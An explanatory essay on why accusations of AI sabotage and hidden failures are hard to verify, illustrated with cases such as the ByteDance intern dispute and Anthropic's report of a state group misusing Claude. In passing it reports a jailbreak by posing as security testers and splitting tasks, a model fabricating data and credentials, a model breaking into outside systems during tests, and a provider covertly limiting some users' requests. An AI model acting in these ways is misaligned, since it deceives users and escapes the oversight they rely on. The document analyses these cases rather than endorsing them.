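# Unverifiable accusations of sabotage and concealed failures between AI developers, states and rivals

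## What makes an accusation about AI impossible to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, their customers, their competitors and governments accuse one another of secret wrongdoing. Some accuse a developer of making a model's answers worse without telling the user, or of hiding safety failures. Others allege that a rival copied a model, or that a supplier hid a means of control in a chip or program. In many of these disputes, one party holds the records that would settle the matter, such as server logs or intelligence files, and may have legitimate reasons not to publish them. Everyone else has to decide how much to believe without seeing the records.

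An accusation of sabotage at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, turned out to be partly right. In October 2024, users of Chinese social media spread the story that an intern had sabotaged the training of an AI model, disrupting a cluster of more than 8,000 H100 GPUs (the processors on which developers train large models) and costing the company tens of millions of dollars. In a public statement reported in Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training project, but called the online accounts of the damage exaggerated. It also denied any effect on its commercial projects or its large language models. BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports the same confirmation and ByteDance's denial that the damage exceeded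 $10 million.

ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. A Beijing district court accepted the case, which is a procedural step and not a finding of guilt. The article also cites an unnamed source inside ByteDance who said the former intern had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. So even the "confirmed" half of the story rests on the word of ByteDance, which is an interested party and held the logs.

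### Four claims in one accusation

The rumour combined four claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that somebody tampered with the training, that the intern did it, that he meant to do damage, and that the damage amounted to tens of millions of dollars.

To prove tampering, an investigator needs the altered code or files, and ideally a second training run without the alteration. Wu (2024) relays an account from the Chinese outlet Jiemian in which the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to put destructive code into models that his team shared. Training became unstable and fell short of expectations, and a ByteDance machine-learning team could not work out why. Training can also become unstable without tampering, so a team that saw only the instability had no proof of sabotage.

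Attribution, meaning tying the act to a person, requires access logs and account records. These identify a login, but the person using it may be a careless colleague or a thief with a stolen password. An investigator therefore wants further evidence, such as activity on the suspect's own machine when the act occurred.

Intent is even harder to establish, because a clumsy code change can wreck a training run as thoroughly as a malicious one. Useful evidence would show what the person knew and whether he tried to hide it. ByteDance's internal notice gave a motive, dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources, but many employees have that grievance and sabotage nothing. Concealment would be stronger evidence. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes social media posts, some of which claimed that the intern sat in meetings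 about the problem while "pretending to be clueless." That claim would be real evidence of intent if someone who attended the meetings testified to it, but as a social media post it is another rumour.

The harm is mostly a matter of arithmetic, provided that someone has the job records. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an hour on one GPU costs $2. A cluster of 8,000 then costs $16,000 an hour, and a loss of $10 million would require about 26 days of wasted work by the entire cluster. A loss of $1.1 million, the sum in the lawsuit, would require a little under three days. ByteDance's scheduling records would show which figure is nearer the truth, or whether the cluster in question was anything like that size. (The sum that a company demands in court is no measurement of its loss either.)

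People regularly present proof of one claim as proof of all four. The headline of Rogelberg's article states $10 million in damages as fact, but the text calls the figure alleged and includes ByteDance's denial. A reader who learns that the company did dismiss someone will easily assume that the damage is confirmed too. Futurism came across a version in which the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs, which is a different act. An accused party can also exploit this confusion by refuting an inflated damage figure and letting the audience conclude that nothing much happened.

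A weaker accusation, common in disputes between governments and their suppliers, is that the accused *could* do something harmful. Evidence for this may justify precautions, but it does not show that the accused has done it.

### Who can see what

An AI developer has access to the most evidence. It holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, and it knows what data the model was trained on. It can use its server logs to find which version of the model answered a given request, and with what settings and hidden instructions. It also has account records of who paid and where they connected from, which matter when it accuses a rival of distillation (training a model on the outputs of another).

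A developer can sincerely deny a failure and be wrong, because it may not know everything its own records contain. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model might have reached the open internet, and disclosed three break-ins into other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

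A customer can see its own prompts, the model's answers, the time and the bill. It can also repeat a request and compare the results. It normally cannot inspect the weights unless the developer has published them, and it cannot see any hidden instructions that the provider has added. This became a public dispute in June 2026, when researchers noticed a passage in the public system card for Claude Fable 5, the document in which Anthropic reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic had written that it would limit the model's effectiveness on some requests about building frontier AI without notifying the user. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called this "secret sabotage" (Fortune, 2026). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* makes the more exact objection that a researcher would never know whether the limits had affected a particular request.

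As a buyer, a government sees what other customers see, plus whatever its contract entitles it to. Unlike other customers, it may also be able to question a company's staff under oath or compel the company to hand over records, if the company is within its territory. These powers are weaker against foreign companies, so officials rely on intelligence such as intercepted messages and informants. Publishing that material can expose how a spy service obtained it, so officials often ask the public to accept their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

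Outside reviewers can check more than the public but less than the developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted version of its assessment of the risk that one of its models would commit sabotage, while the public got a redacted one. METR could tell readers whether the omissions seemed reasonable and whether the argument was sound. This is valuable, but Anthropic supplied the material, so a reader who distrusts Anthropic must still trust METR to have noticed anything missing.

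### Why a bad answer proves so little

With ordinary software, a customer who suspects tampering can run the same input twice and expect the same output. Language models normally lack this consistency because the provider's software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities the model computes for every possible next token. Two identical questions can therefore get answers of different quality even when nobody has tampered with the model.

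Switching off the random draw does not fully fix this. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds long lists of numbers. The order can change the result because computers round as they go. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order gets 100, because it rounds back to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. In a model, such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

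The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, whose researchers identified this changing load on the server as the main reason identical requests get different answers. Suiche, in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, reports that in their test, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs, which all matched for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

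Rounding explains why answers differ at busy hours, but nothing in the mechanism favours worse answers over better ones, so a real drop in average quality would need another cause. Suiche therefore seems too quick to suggest that rounding might explain why some users find Claude less reliable during the day, when traffic is heavy. The variation can also be avoided. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers built replacement routines into SGLang, a program for running models, so that the way it adds numbers does not depend on the batch size. A provider that adopted such routines and recorded its settings would make a later complaint much easier to test.

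A customer can therefore conclude almost nothing from one poor answer, and a fair comparison takes many repetitions under similar conditions. Even a convincing drop in average quality doesn't establish intent, because a faulty update, a cheaper configuration or a deliberate limit on certain users could each cause it. Telling these apart requires knowing what the provider's staff decided and why, which repeated prompts can't reveal.

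### Unverified and unverifiable

An accusation is *unverified* if nobody independent has checked it yet, although the evidence to check it could be obtained. It is *unverifiable* if outsiders cannot check it because the deciding evidence is secret, lost or was never recorded. People use the words interchangeably, but calling an unverified claim unverifiable gives everyone an excuse not to look for the evidence. The opposite mistake implies that proof will come.

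The labels "unverified" and "unverifiable" apply to each of the four claims separately. ByteDance's losses were unverified in 2024 rather than unverifiable, because a court could have asked for the scheduling records. It may be impossible to verify what the intern was thinking when he changed the code, if he did change it.

A claim can also move between the two classes. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, a complaint that a customer could have checked on day 30 may be unverifiable on day 31. An unverifiable claim usually becomes checkable only if whoever holds the evidence decides to disclose it or a court orders them to. After the outcry over Fable 5, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026). Customers could then hope to see when the limits applied to new requests, but earlier requests remained as hard to check as before.

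### Weighing evidence that falls short of proof

Few of these disputes produce a confession or a complete set of logs, so outsiders need a way of giving partial evidence its due. Probability theory supplies a simple rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. Suppose a customer suspects that a provider is secretly making its coding assistant perform worse on one project. Based on how often software fails for ordinary reasons, the customer starts with odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. A test then shows the assistant failing on that project and succeeding on a similar one. Say this pattern would appear 40% of the time with sabotage and 10% of the time without it. The likelihood ratio is 4, and multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives 4 to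 20, or 1 to 5. The probability of sabotage has more than tripled, to about 17%, but sabotage is still unlikely.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who distrusted the provider and began at even odds would reach 80% after seeing the same test. Strong evidence would eventually bring the two observers to agree, but when an accusation is unverifiable that evidence never comes out, so both can reason correctly and still disagree for years.

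Sometimes a figure is available to help judge how likely an accusation is. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2026), so a request picked at random would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being affected. The chance would be much higher for someone whose daily work is training frontier models, and the estimate comes from Anthropic, the accused party.

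By the same rule, some evidence that sounds damning is weak. A developer's refusal to publish its logs is weak evidence because innocent companies also refuse, to protect their customers' privacy and their trade secrets. A chatbot's admissions are weak evidence too. Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera*, a Swedish article that relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes the complaint of Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who says Claude sabotages AI research. He says the model admits its mistakes when he confronts it but cannot explain them. Chatbots readily agree with an insistent user, so such an admission is nearly as likely after an honest error as after sabotage, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Investigators also cannot multiply the ratios of ten complaints as though they were independent if nine of the complainants had read the first.

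Finally, the four claims have to be weighed in sequence. An outsider can find each one at least as likely as not, given the ones before it, and still have good reason to doubt the whole accusation. She might be 90% sure that someone tampered with a system, 80% sure who did it if someone did, 60% sure that it was deliberate if both of those are true, and 50% sure of the reported damage if all three are true. Her probability for the whole accusation is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 22%.

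The table gives one case for each of the main pairs of accuser and accused.

| Parties | Case | Where the deciding evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and developer | Schirano and other users charge that Claude sabotages their work; Anthropic denies training it to do so (Realtid) | Anthropic's training records and server logs |
| Developer and rival | OpenAI alleged in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models | OpenAI's account records, DeepSeek's training data |
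| State and supplier | The Pentagon argued in 2026 that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations; Anthropic denied it | The controls on the installed system |
| State and state | China questioned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips, amid US proposals for location checks on exported chips; Nvidia denied any backdoor | Nvidia's chip designs and firmware |
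| Critic and developer | Ball accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over the hidden limits in Fable 5 (Fortune) | Anthropic's records of which requests it limited |

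## The case for accusing before the evidence can be published

An accuser may have to wait years before outsiders can check the evidence, and some developers and governments choose not to wait. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to spy on companies and governments, but it published no technical data that outsiders could use to test the accusation. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI developers of distilling American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). Evidence of what a foreign government knew usually comes from intelligence.

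### Reasons to speak early

The usual argument for withholding evidence, which intelligence services call protecting sources and methods, is that publishing it would teach the accused how to avoid detection. Callers change phones if a spy agency quotes an intercepted call, and hackers will change their pattern of requests if a developer explains how it gave an earlier group away. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the company shared indicators of compromise with selected organisations. These are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders use to recognise an intrusion. Klein says they were "not something that we wanted to share with the general public."

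Attackers do adapt in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they didn't. Anthropic still published indicators for this group, although the group was better placed than most to make them useless. So the argument for withholding evidence is much stronger for detection methods, which a developer wants to reuse, than for the traces of an operation it has already shut down.

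Delay can also do harm, because a thief can go on copying files while an accuser gathers proof. In one criminal case in the 2026 report, an intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, faster than anyone could assemble evidence for publication.

However, this is an argument for warning people, which an accuser can often do privately and without naming a culprit. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, contacted authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It publicly accused China on 13 November, about seven weeks after that, too late to stop that operation. In its summary post of the same title, Anthropic said it was going public to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. For most of them, how the attack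 worked matters more than who ordered it, though a government ministry or a chip company may well want to know that a particular state is interested in organisations like it.

An accuser can also show the evidence to people who will keep it confidential. Klein said the recipients of Anthropic's indicators included technology firms and research laboratories that had information-sharing agreements with the company. Recipients can check the accusation against their own data, as when a security firm given a suspicious server address searches its records for earlier attacks from that address. But the public learns the result only if a recipient reports it, and Klein did not name any recipients.

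Insiders also have reason to speak without documents, because the documents usually belong to their employer. An employee who knows of a concealed failure may be unable to publish test logs without breaking a contract or the law. If he stays silent until he can, outsiders may never know there was anything to ask about. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* mentions an Anthropic researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Giving up his job is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, and a general worry about an industry is not an accusation that someone hid a particular failure.

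Institutions similarly ask to be believed because a false accusation would damage their reputation. Suppose a careful laboratory announces 60% of its true suspicions and only 6% of its false ones (the figures are invented). The announcement alone, without any published logs, then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Trusting the announcement on this basis is reasonable, and people do the same whenever they believe a reputable doctor. But it requires that the laboratory would suffer for being wrong, which can happen only if somebody can discover the error. When the deciding evidence is secret, the laboratory's reputation may be in very little danger.

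David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, probably makes the best argument for tolerating incomplete reports. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, quotes his observation that the public knew of the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. Agranovich warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless others reward or require it. A developer that finds hackers among its customers can quietly close their accounts, and critics who attack every report for what it leaves out make that option more attractive. This is a reason to reward companies for reporting misuse, but it doesn't make any particular claim in a report more likely to be true.

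### How sure an accuser needs to be

All of these arguments count the cost of silence, which an accuser has to set against the cost of accusing someone innocent. The standard rule is to speak when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the accused is guilty, B is the harm that speaking prevents if so, and C is the harm that the charge does if the accused is innocent. Rearranging gives the threshold:

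p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a true charge prevents nine times as much harm as a false one causes, so that B is 9 and C is 1. The threshold for speaking is then 10% confidence. At 20%, speaking prevents an expected 1.8 units of harm (0.2 × 9) and causes an expected 0.8 (0.8 × 1), so the accuser should speak even though the accused is probably innocent. If the two harms are equal, the threshold rises to 50%, and if a false charge does four times as much harm as a true one prevents, it rises to 80%.

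The rule is sound, but an accuser can easily overstate B, which should include only the harm that the public accusation itself prevents. If private warnings have already prevented eight of the nine units, a public accusation can prevent just one more, and the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. This is why Anthropic's seven-week gap matters. The urgency that justified the bans and warnings on thin evidence cannot also justify a later public charge against a government.

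The accuser normally estimates both harms itself, and a laboratory that studies dangerous misuse may overestimate the danger in good faith. Suppose it believes B is 9 when the true figure is 1. At 30% confidence, it expects to prevent 2.7 units of harm and cause 0.7, so it makes the accusation. In fact, the accusation prevents an expected 0.3 units and still causes 0.7. Outsiders can't easily correct the estimate, because the accuser is often keeping the size of the threat secret too.

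The accuser may also count only its own losses. If a false charge causes a loss of 1 unit to the accuser and 9 to the accused and anyone else caught up in the quarrel, the total loss is 10. With B at 9, the proper threshold is then 10/19, or about 53%, but an accuser that counts only its own loss will go ahead at any probability above 10%.

Publicity makes this worse. If the accuser gains G from the attention whether or not the charge is true, its private rule becomes:

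p × B + G > (1 − p) × C

Once G is as large as the cost C that it expects to bear itself, it profits from speaking at any probability above zero.

This rule also conflicts with the appeal to reputation. A laboratory that makes an accusation whenever its confidence passes 10% will be wrong almost nine times in ten in cases near that threshold, so it can't fairly ask the public to treat an accusation alone as strong evidence. It can resolve the conflict by publishing the probability with the accusation, so that possible victims can take precautions at 15% without everyone else treating the accused as guilty.

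### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese state group

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002. It said the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that it had confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It did not name any of the victims. By its account, the operators pretended to be security professionals doing defensive tests and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

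The accusation therefore claimed that someone had misused Claude, that the model had needed little human help, and that the Chinese state was behind the misuse. Reporters introduced errors as the story spread. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but that was the number targeted. A Bloomberg reporter who asked the Chinese foreign ministry for comment described the campaign as one against Anthropic itself.

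Anthropic expressed different degrees of certainty about the Chinese connection. In the full report it stated the connection as a fact, but in the summary post it wrote that it made the assessment "with high confidence", without giving a percentage. On a witness form for a congressional hearing that December, Graham (2025), the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, called it "the CCP-sponsored cyberespionage campaign" (CCP means Chinese Communist Party), without qualification. A member of Congress who read only that form would not have known that the attribution was a judgement. By September 2026 the company was describing the same operation as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". It gave no reason for the softer wording, which may be only a change of style.

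The report gave no grounds for the attribution, but Klein gave some to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not disclose everything that pointed to China.

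These grounds vary a lot in strength. Office hours and a holiday suggest that the operators lived in China, but employees of a private Chinese company would keep the same calendar, so the pattern is weak evidence of state involvement. The choice of targets is better evidence of state direction, although criminals also attack banks and technology firms. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence if, say, the group had used a server that earlier state hackers controlled and nobody else could reach, but it would be weak if the group had merely rented from the same hosting company. Klein's description leaves both possibilities open, and published indicators would have helped outsiders judge between them.

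Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but if both discreet and careless conduct would point to a Chinese intelligence service, the group's conduct can't count as evidence for or against the service's involvement.

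The missing indicators drew most of the criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," and argued that existing defences would detect the ordinary tools the group had used. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders neither an indicator nor an "attribution hint". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the company did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information. Jen Easterly, a former director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

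Several critics were disputing the claim about autonomy. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asks why attackers should get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Klein conceded that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. The figure of 80–90% covers only the *tactical* work, so it leaves that labour out. These objections don't affect the question of whether the people who built the framework worked for China.

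Others attacked Anthropic's motives. After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for urgent AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that hope to shape regulation to suit themselves (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*). LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built its AI strategy on openly released models, which he said such people wanted to regulate out of existence. The report advertised how capable Claude was, but it also disclosed that hackers had got past the model's safeguards, and that Claude had invented data and claimed to have passwords that didn't work. A company making up a story for publicity might well have left those details out, so outright invention is unlikely, but this hardly affects the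 case for attributing the operation to China.

China answered the day after publication. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025) records Lin as saying that he was not familiar with the specifics, that the accusation was groundless and lacked evidence, and that China opposes hacking. A government would say much the same whether or not it had sent the hackers, so the denial is almost no evidence either way. Anthropic had also made the denial easy, because it had published no evidence for Lin to rebut.

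Congress then took up the charge without testing it. The letter in which the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's own report, so it is not an independent source. A victim that had examined its own systems could corroborate the charge, as could a recipient of the private indicators that said publicly where they led, but neither seems to have come forward. By the definitions above, much of the attribution is unverified rather than unverifiable, because people outside Anthropic have the indicators. Outsiders may never be able to check whatever Klein could not disclose.

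Anthropic's handling of the Russian case in 2026 shows how much more evidence an accuser can offer without revealing its methods. It published indicators that a sceptic could search for on a network, and pointed to public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. That July, Microsoft had already published its own investigation of the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, so a sceptic could also compare the two companies' findings. Anthropic may have relied on Microsoft's conclusion, in which case the two attributions may not be fully independent. Martin reports that security experts largely applauded.

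## The case for doubting accusations made without public evidence

Sceptics argue that outsiders should give little weight to an accusation made without public evidence, however confident it sounds, because the accuser often gains from being believed and loses little if it is wrong. When Anthropic published indicators in the Russian case, it gave outsiders a way to catch its mistakes. An accuser that publishes only its conclusion runs much less risk of being proved wrong.

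### When a false charge pays

Suppose an accuser gains something if people believe a false charge and pays a penalty if someone refutes it. If r is the chance of refutation, the false charge pays on average when

gain × (1 − r) > penalty × r

which rearranges to

r < gain / (gain + penalty)

Suppose an accuser gains 10 units if its charge is not refuted and loses 30 if it is. On average, the accuser comes out ahead whenever the chance of refutation is below 25%. At 20% its expected gain is 2 units (8 − 6), and at 30% its expected loss is 2 units (7 − 9).

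When a charge can't be verified, r falls towards zero. Refuting a charge usually takes records that the accused holds, and the accused may prefer to leave a false charge unanswered rather than show its training data or chip designs to competitors. If the accuser's evidence is also secret, nobody else can check it for flaws. With r at 2%, the same false charge earns an expected 9.2 units, and the penalty would have to be 49 times the gain to deter it.

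The formula also assumes that a refutation wipes out the accuser's gain, but refutations often come after an investor has put the money elsewhere or a legislature has passed the law. If the accuser keeps its 10 units even after a refutation, the threshold rises from 25% to 33%.

These problems can arise even when an accuser sincerely believes its charge. It still has to decide how carefully to check the charge, and it gains little from checking if nobody is likely to discover an error. If the careful laboratory imagined earlier, whose announcements had a likelihood ratio of 10, began to announce 30% of its false suspicions instead of 6%, the ratio would fall to 2, and outsiders would be unable to notice the change.

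### Who gains from being believed

Commercial rivals have the most obvious motive for accusing each other. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, left its board in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The next year he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose by accepting billions of dollars from Microsoft. *Elon Musk's 'relentless' campaign to undermine us must stop, says OpenAI* (Nayak) describes the counterclaims OpenAI filed in April 2025. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to sabotage its success, for xAI's benefit, through lawsuits, social media posts and attacks in the press. It alleged that he had privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, its $100 billion venture with Oracle and SoftBank, and it called his $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI that February a "sham bid". Musk had earlier accused OpenAI of making investors promise not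 to fund rivals such as xAI, an accusation OpenAI denied.

OpenAI was using "sabotage" loosely. Musk sued, posted and bid openly, so the dispute over those acts is about his purpose. As evidence that the bid wasn't serious, OpenAI said the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in a novel by Iain Banks. But a serious buyer could also have chosen the figure as a joke. The Stargate allegation is easier to check, because the investors whom Musk supposedly approached could testify.

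Both companies were also competing for investors' money, which gave each a reason to discredit the other before any court had ruled. OpenAI said the bid was meant to obstruct its fundraising. Yet about a week before filing the counterclaims, OpenAI had completed a $40 billion funding round at a $300 billion valuation, almost double its valuation the previous October. The bid evidently did not prevent that round, but it may have made fundraising harder, and it could still have been intended to obstruct it.

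An accuser can stand to gain from a lawsuit. According to Ruwitch (2026), a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over up to $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation, so Musk would have gained mainly from his other demands, the removal of OpenAI's leaders and the dismantling of its for-profit arm. But suing also exposes the accuser to sworn testimony and demands for documents, which makes refutation more likely than after a post on social media.

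The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether either side's accusations were true. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the jurors never weighed the merits. Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Musk's allegation at trial that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "stole a charity", and OpenAI's lawyers' description of the suit as "a case of sour grapes". After two years and extensive testimony, both sides could still repeat these charges. The Mendocino Voice (2026) adds that the trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, leaving the rest, and the counterclaims, for later.

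A large laboratory could also profit indirectly from alarming stories about AI, including accusations that someone has misused it, because they may lead to regulation that hurts smaller rivals more. If a new law required every developer to pay $5 million a year for audits (an invented figure), a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, while a ten-person startup might close. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage in October 2025, a month before LeCun made the same charge about the GTG-1002 report. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks's claim that the company was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups.

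Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written of "appropriate fears" about AI. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's approach as "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" in a statement quoted by Market Briefs. A company seeking regulatory capture would give the same answer, so a better test would be whether the rules that Anthropic supports fall mainly on small competitors or on companies like itself.

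Governments gain when an accusation discredits a rival state or justifies sanctions against it. They also like to appear good at catching hackers, since this may deter future attacks. In 2007, during a quarrel with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, a flood of junk traffic knocked Estonian websites offline. Estonian officials blamed Russia, which denied it, but the person Estonia later fined for the attack was an ethnic Russian citizen of Estonia. His conviction doesn't clear the Russian state, which could have encouraged him or others, but the case shows that an early accusation can go well beyond what anyone later proves.

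Some accusers only want attention. The social media users who put ByteDance's losses in the tens of millions of dollars had a dramatic story to tell, and people who post under a pseudonym risk almost no penalty.

### Why costless claims say so little

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it, whether it is true or false, does not itself make the sender better or worse off. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such messages can convey. A sender knows the truth, and a receiver who does not know it chooses an action that affects them both. The receiver also knows which way the sender is biased and allows for it. In equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

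Suppose an accuser has discovered wrongdoing with a severity between 0 and 100, every value being equally likely beforehand. The audience wants its response to match the severity, but the accuser wants a response 10 points stronger. If the audience believed the exact figures accusers reported, an accuser who had found a severity of 30 would report 40, and the audience would learn to distrust the figures.

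Two vague words can survive, "minor" for anything below 30 and "serious" for anything above it. The audience meets "minor" with a response of 15 and "serious" with one of 65, the averages of the two ranges. An accuser who has found exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference. With a less severe finding it does better by saying "minor", and with a more severe one by saying "serious", so it has no reason to lie. The general formula for the boundary is

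boundary = 50 − 2 × bias

As the bias grows, the boundary falls and the accuser says "serious" in more cases. At a bias of 25 the boundary reaches zero, so the accuser says "serious" every time and the audience learns nothing. This example uses the version of the model in *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) slides for an MIT course. The slides also cover a sender who always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions. No message from such a sender is informative, so the audience learns nothing from an accuser who wants people to believe the charge regardless of the facts.

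Even a heavily biased accuser can be informative about details it has no stake in. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The customer can't trust the seller's praise, but can trust the seller's word on which of the two is better, because the seller doesn't care which one sells. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a laboratory that wants publicity for an attack may have no reason to lie about which of two departments the hackers entered.

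Few real accusations carry no consequences for the accuser. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a scale that runs from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify whatever they disclose. A statement under oath falls somewhere between, since perjury is punishable if someone can prove it. Publishing indicators moves an accusation towards the verifiable end, but saying "we have high confidence" hardly moves it.

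### The blame game

A state that knows who attacked it may still gain nothing by saying so. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) analyse this choice in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, using a game between a possible attacker and its victim. The attacker first decides whether to attack. If it does, the victim decides whether to blame it publicly.

The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, for instance because the victim can retaliate or exposure would embarrass the attacker diplomatically. The victim is "knowledgeable" if it can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. A victim that isn't knowledgeable may be unable to attribute the attack convincingly or to judge whether blame would hurt the attacker. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable but can only estimate how likely the victim is to be knowledgeable. The table gives the victim's payoffs,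 excluding the damage from the attack itself, which the victim suffers anyway.

| Victim's choice | Attacker is vulnerable | Attacker is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Gains g | Loses c if knowledgeable, C if not |
| Stay silent | Loses N if knowledgeable, n if not | Loses N if knowledgeable, n if not |

Silence harms the government because the public resents inaction, especially when the government seems to know the culprit, so N is at least as large as n. A victim that blames an attacker it cannot hurt looks weak and may provoke retaliation. Blame does more harm when the victim has little evidence, so C is at least as large as c.

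A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if N is greater than c, meaning that silence would cost more than a futile accusation. A victim that isn't knowledgeable has to rely on v, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, and it speaks when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

If g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure that blame will hurt. If public anger then raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 20%. The victim now makes an accusation it would have kept to itself before, although its evidence hasn't changed.

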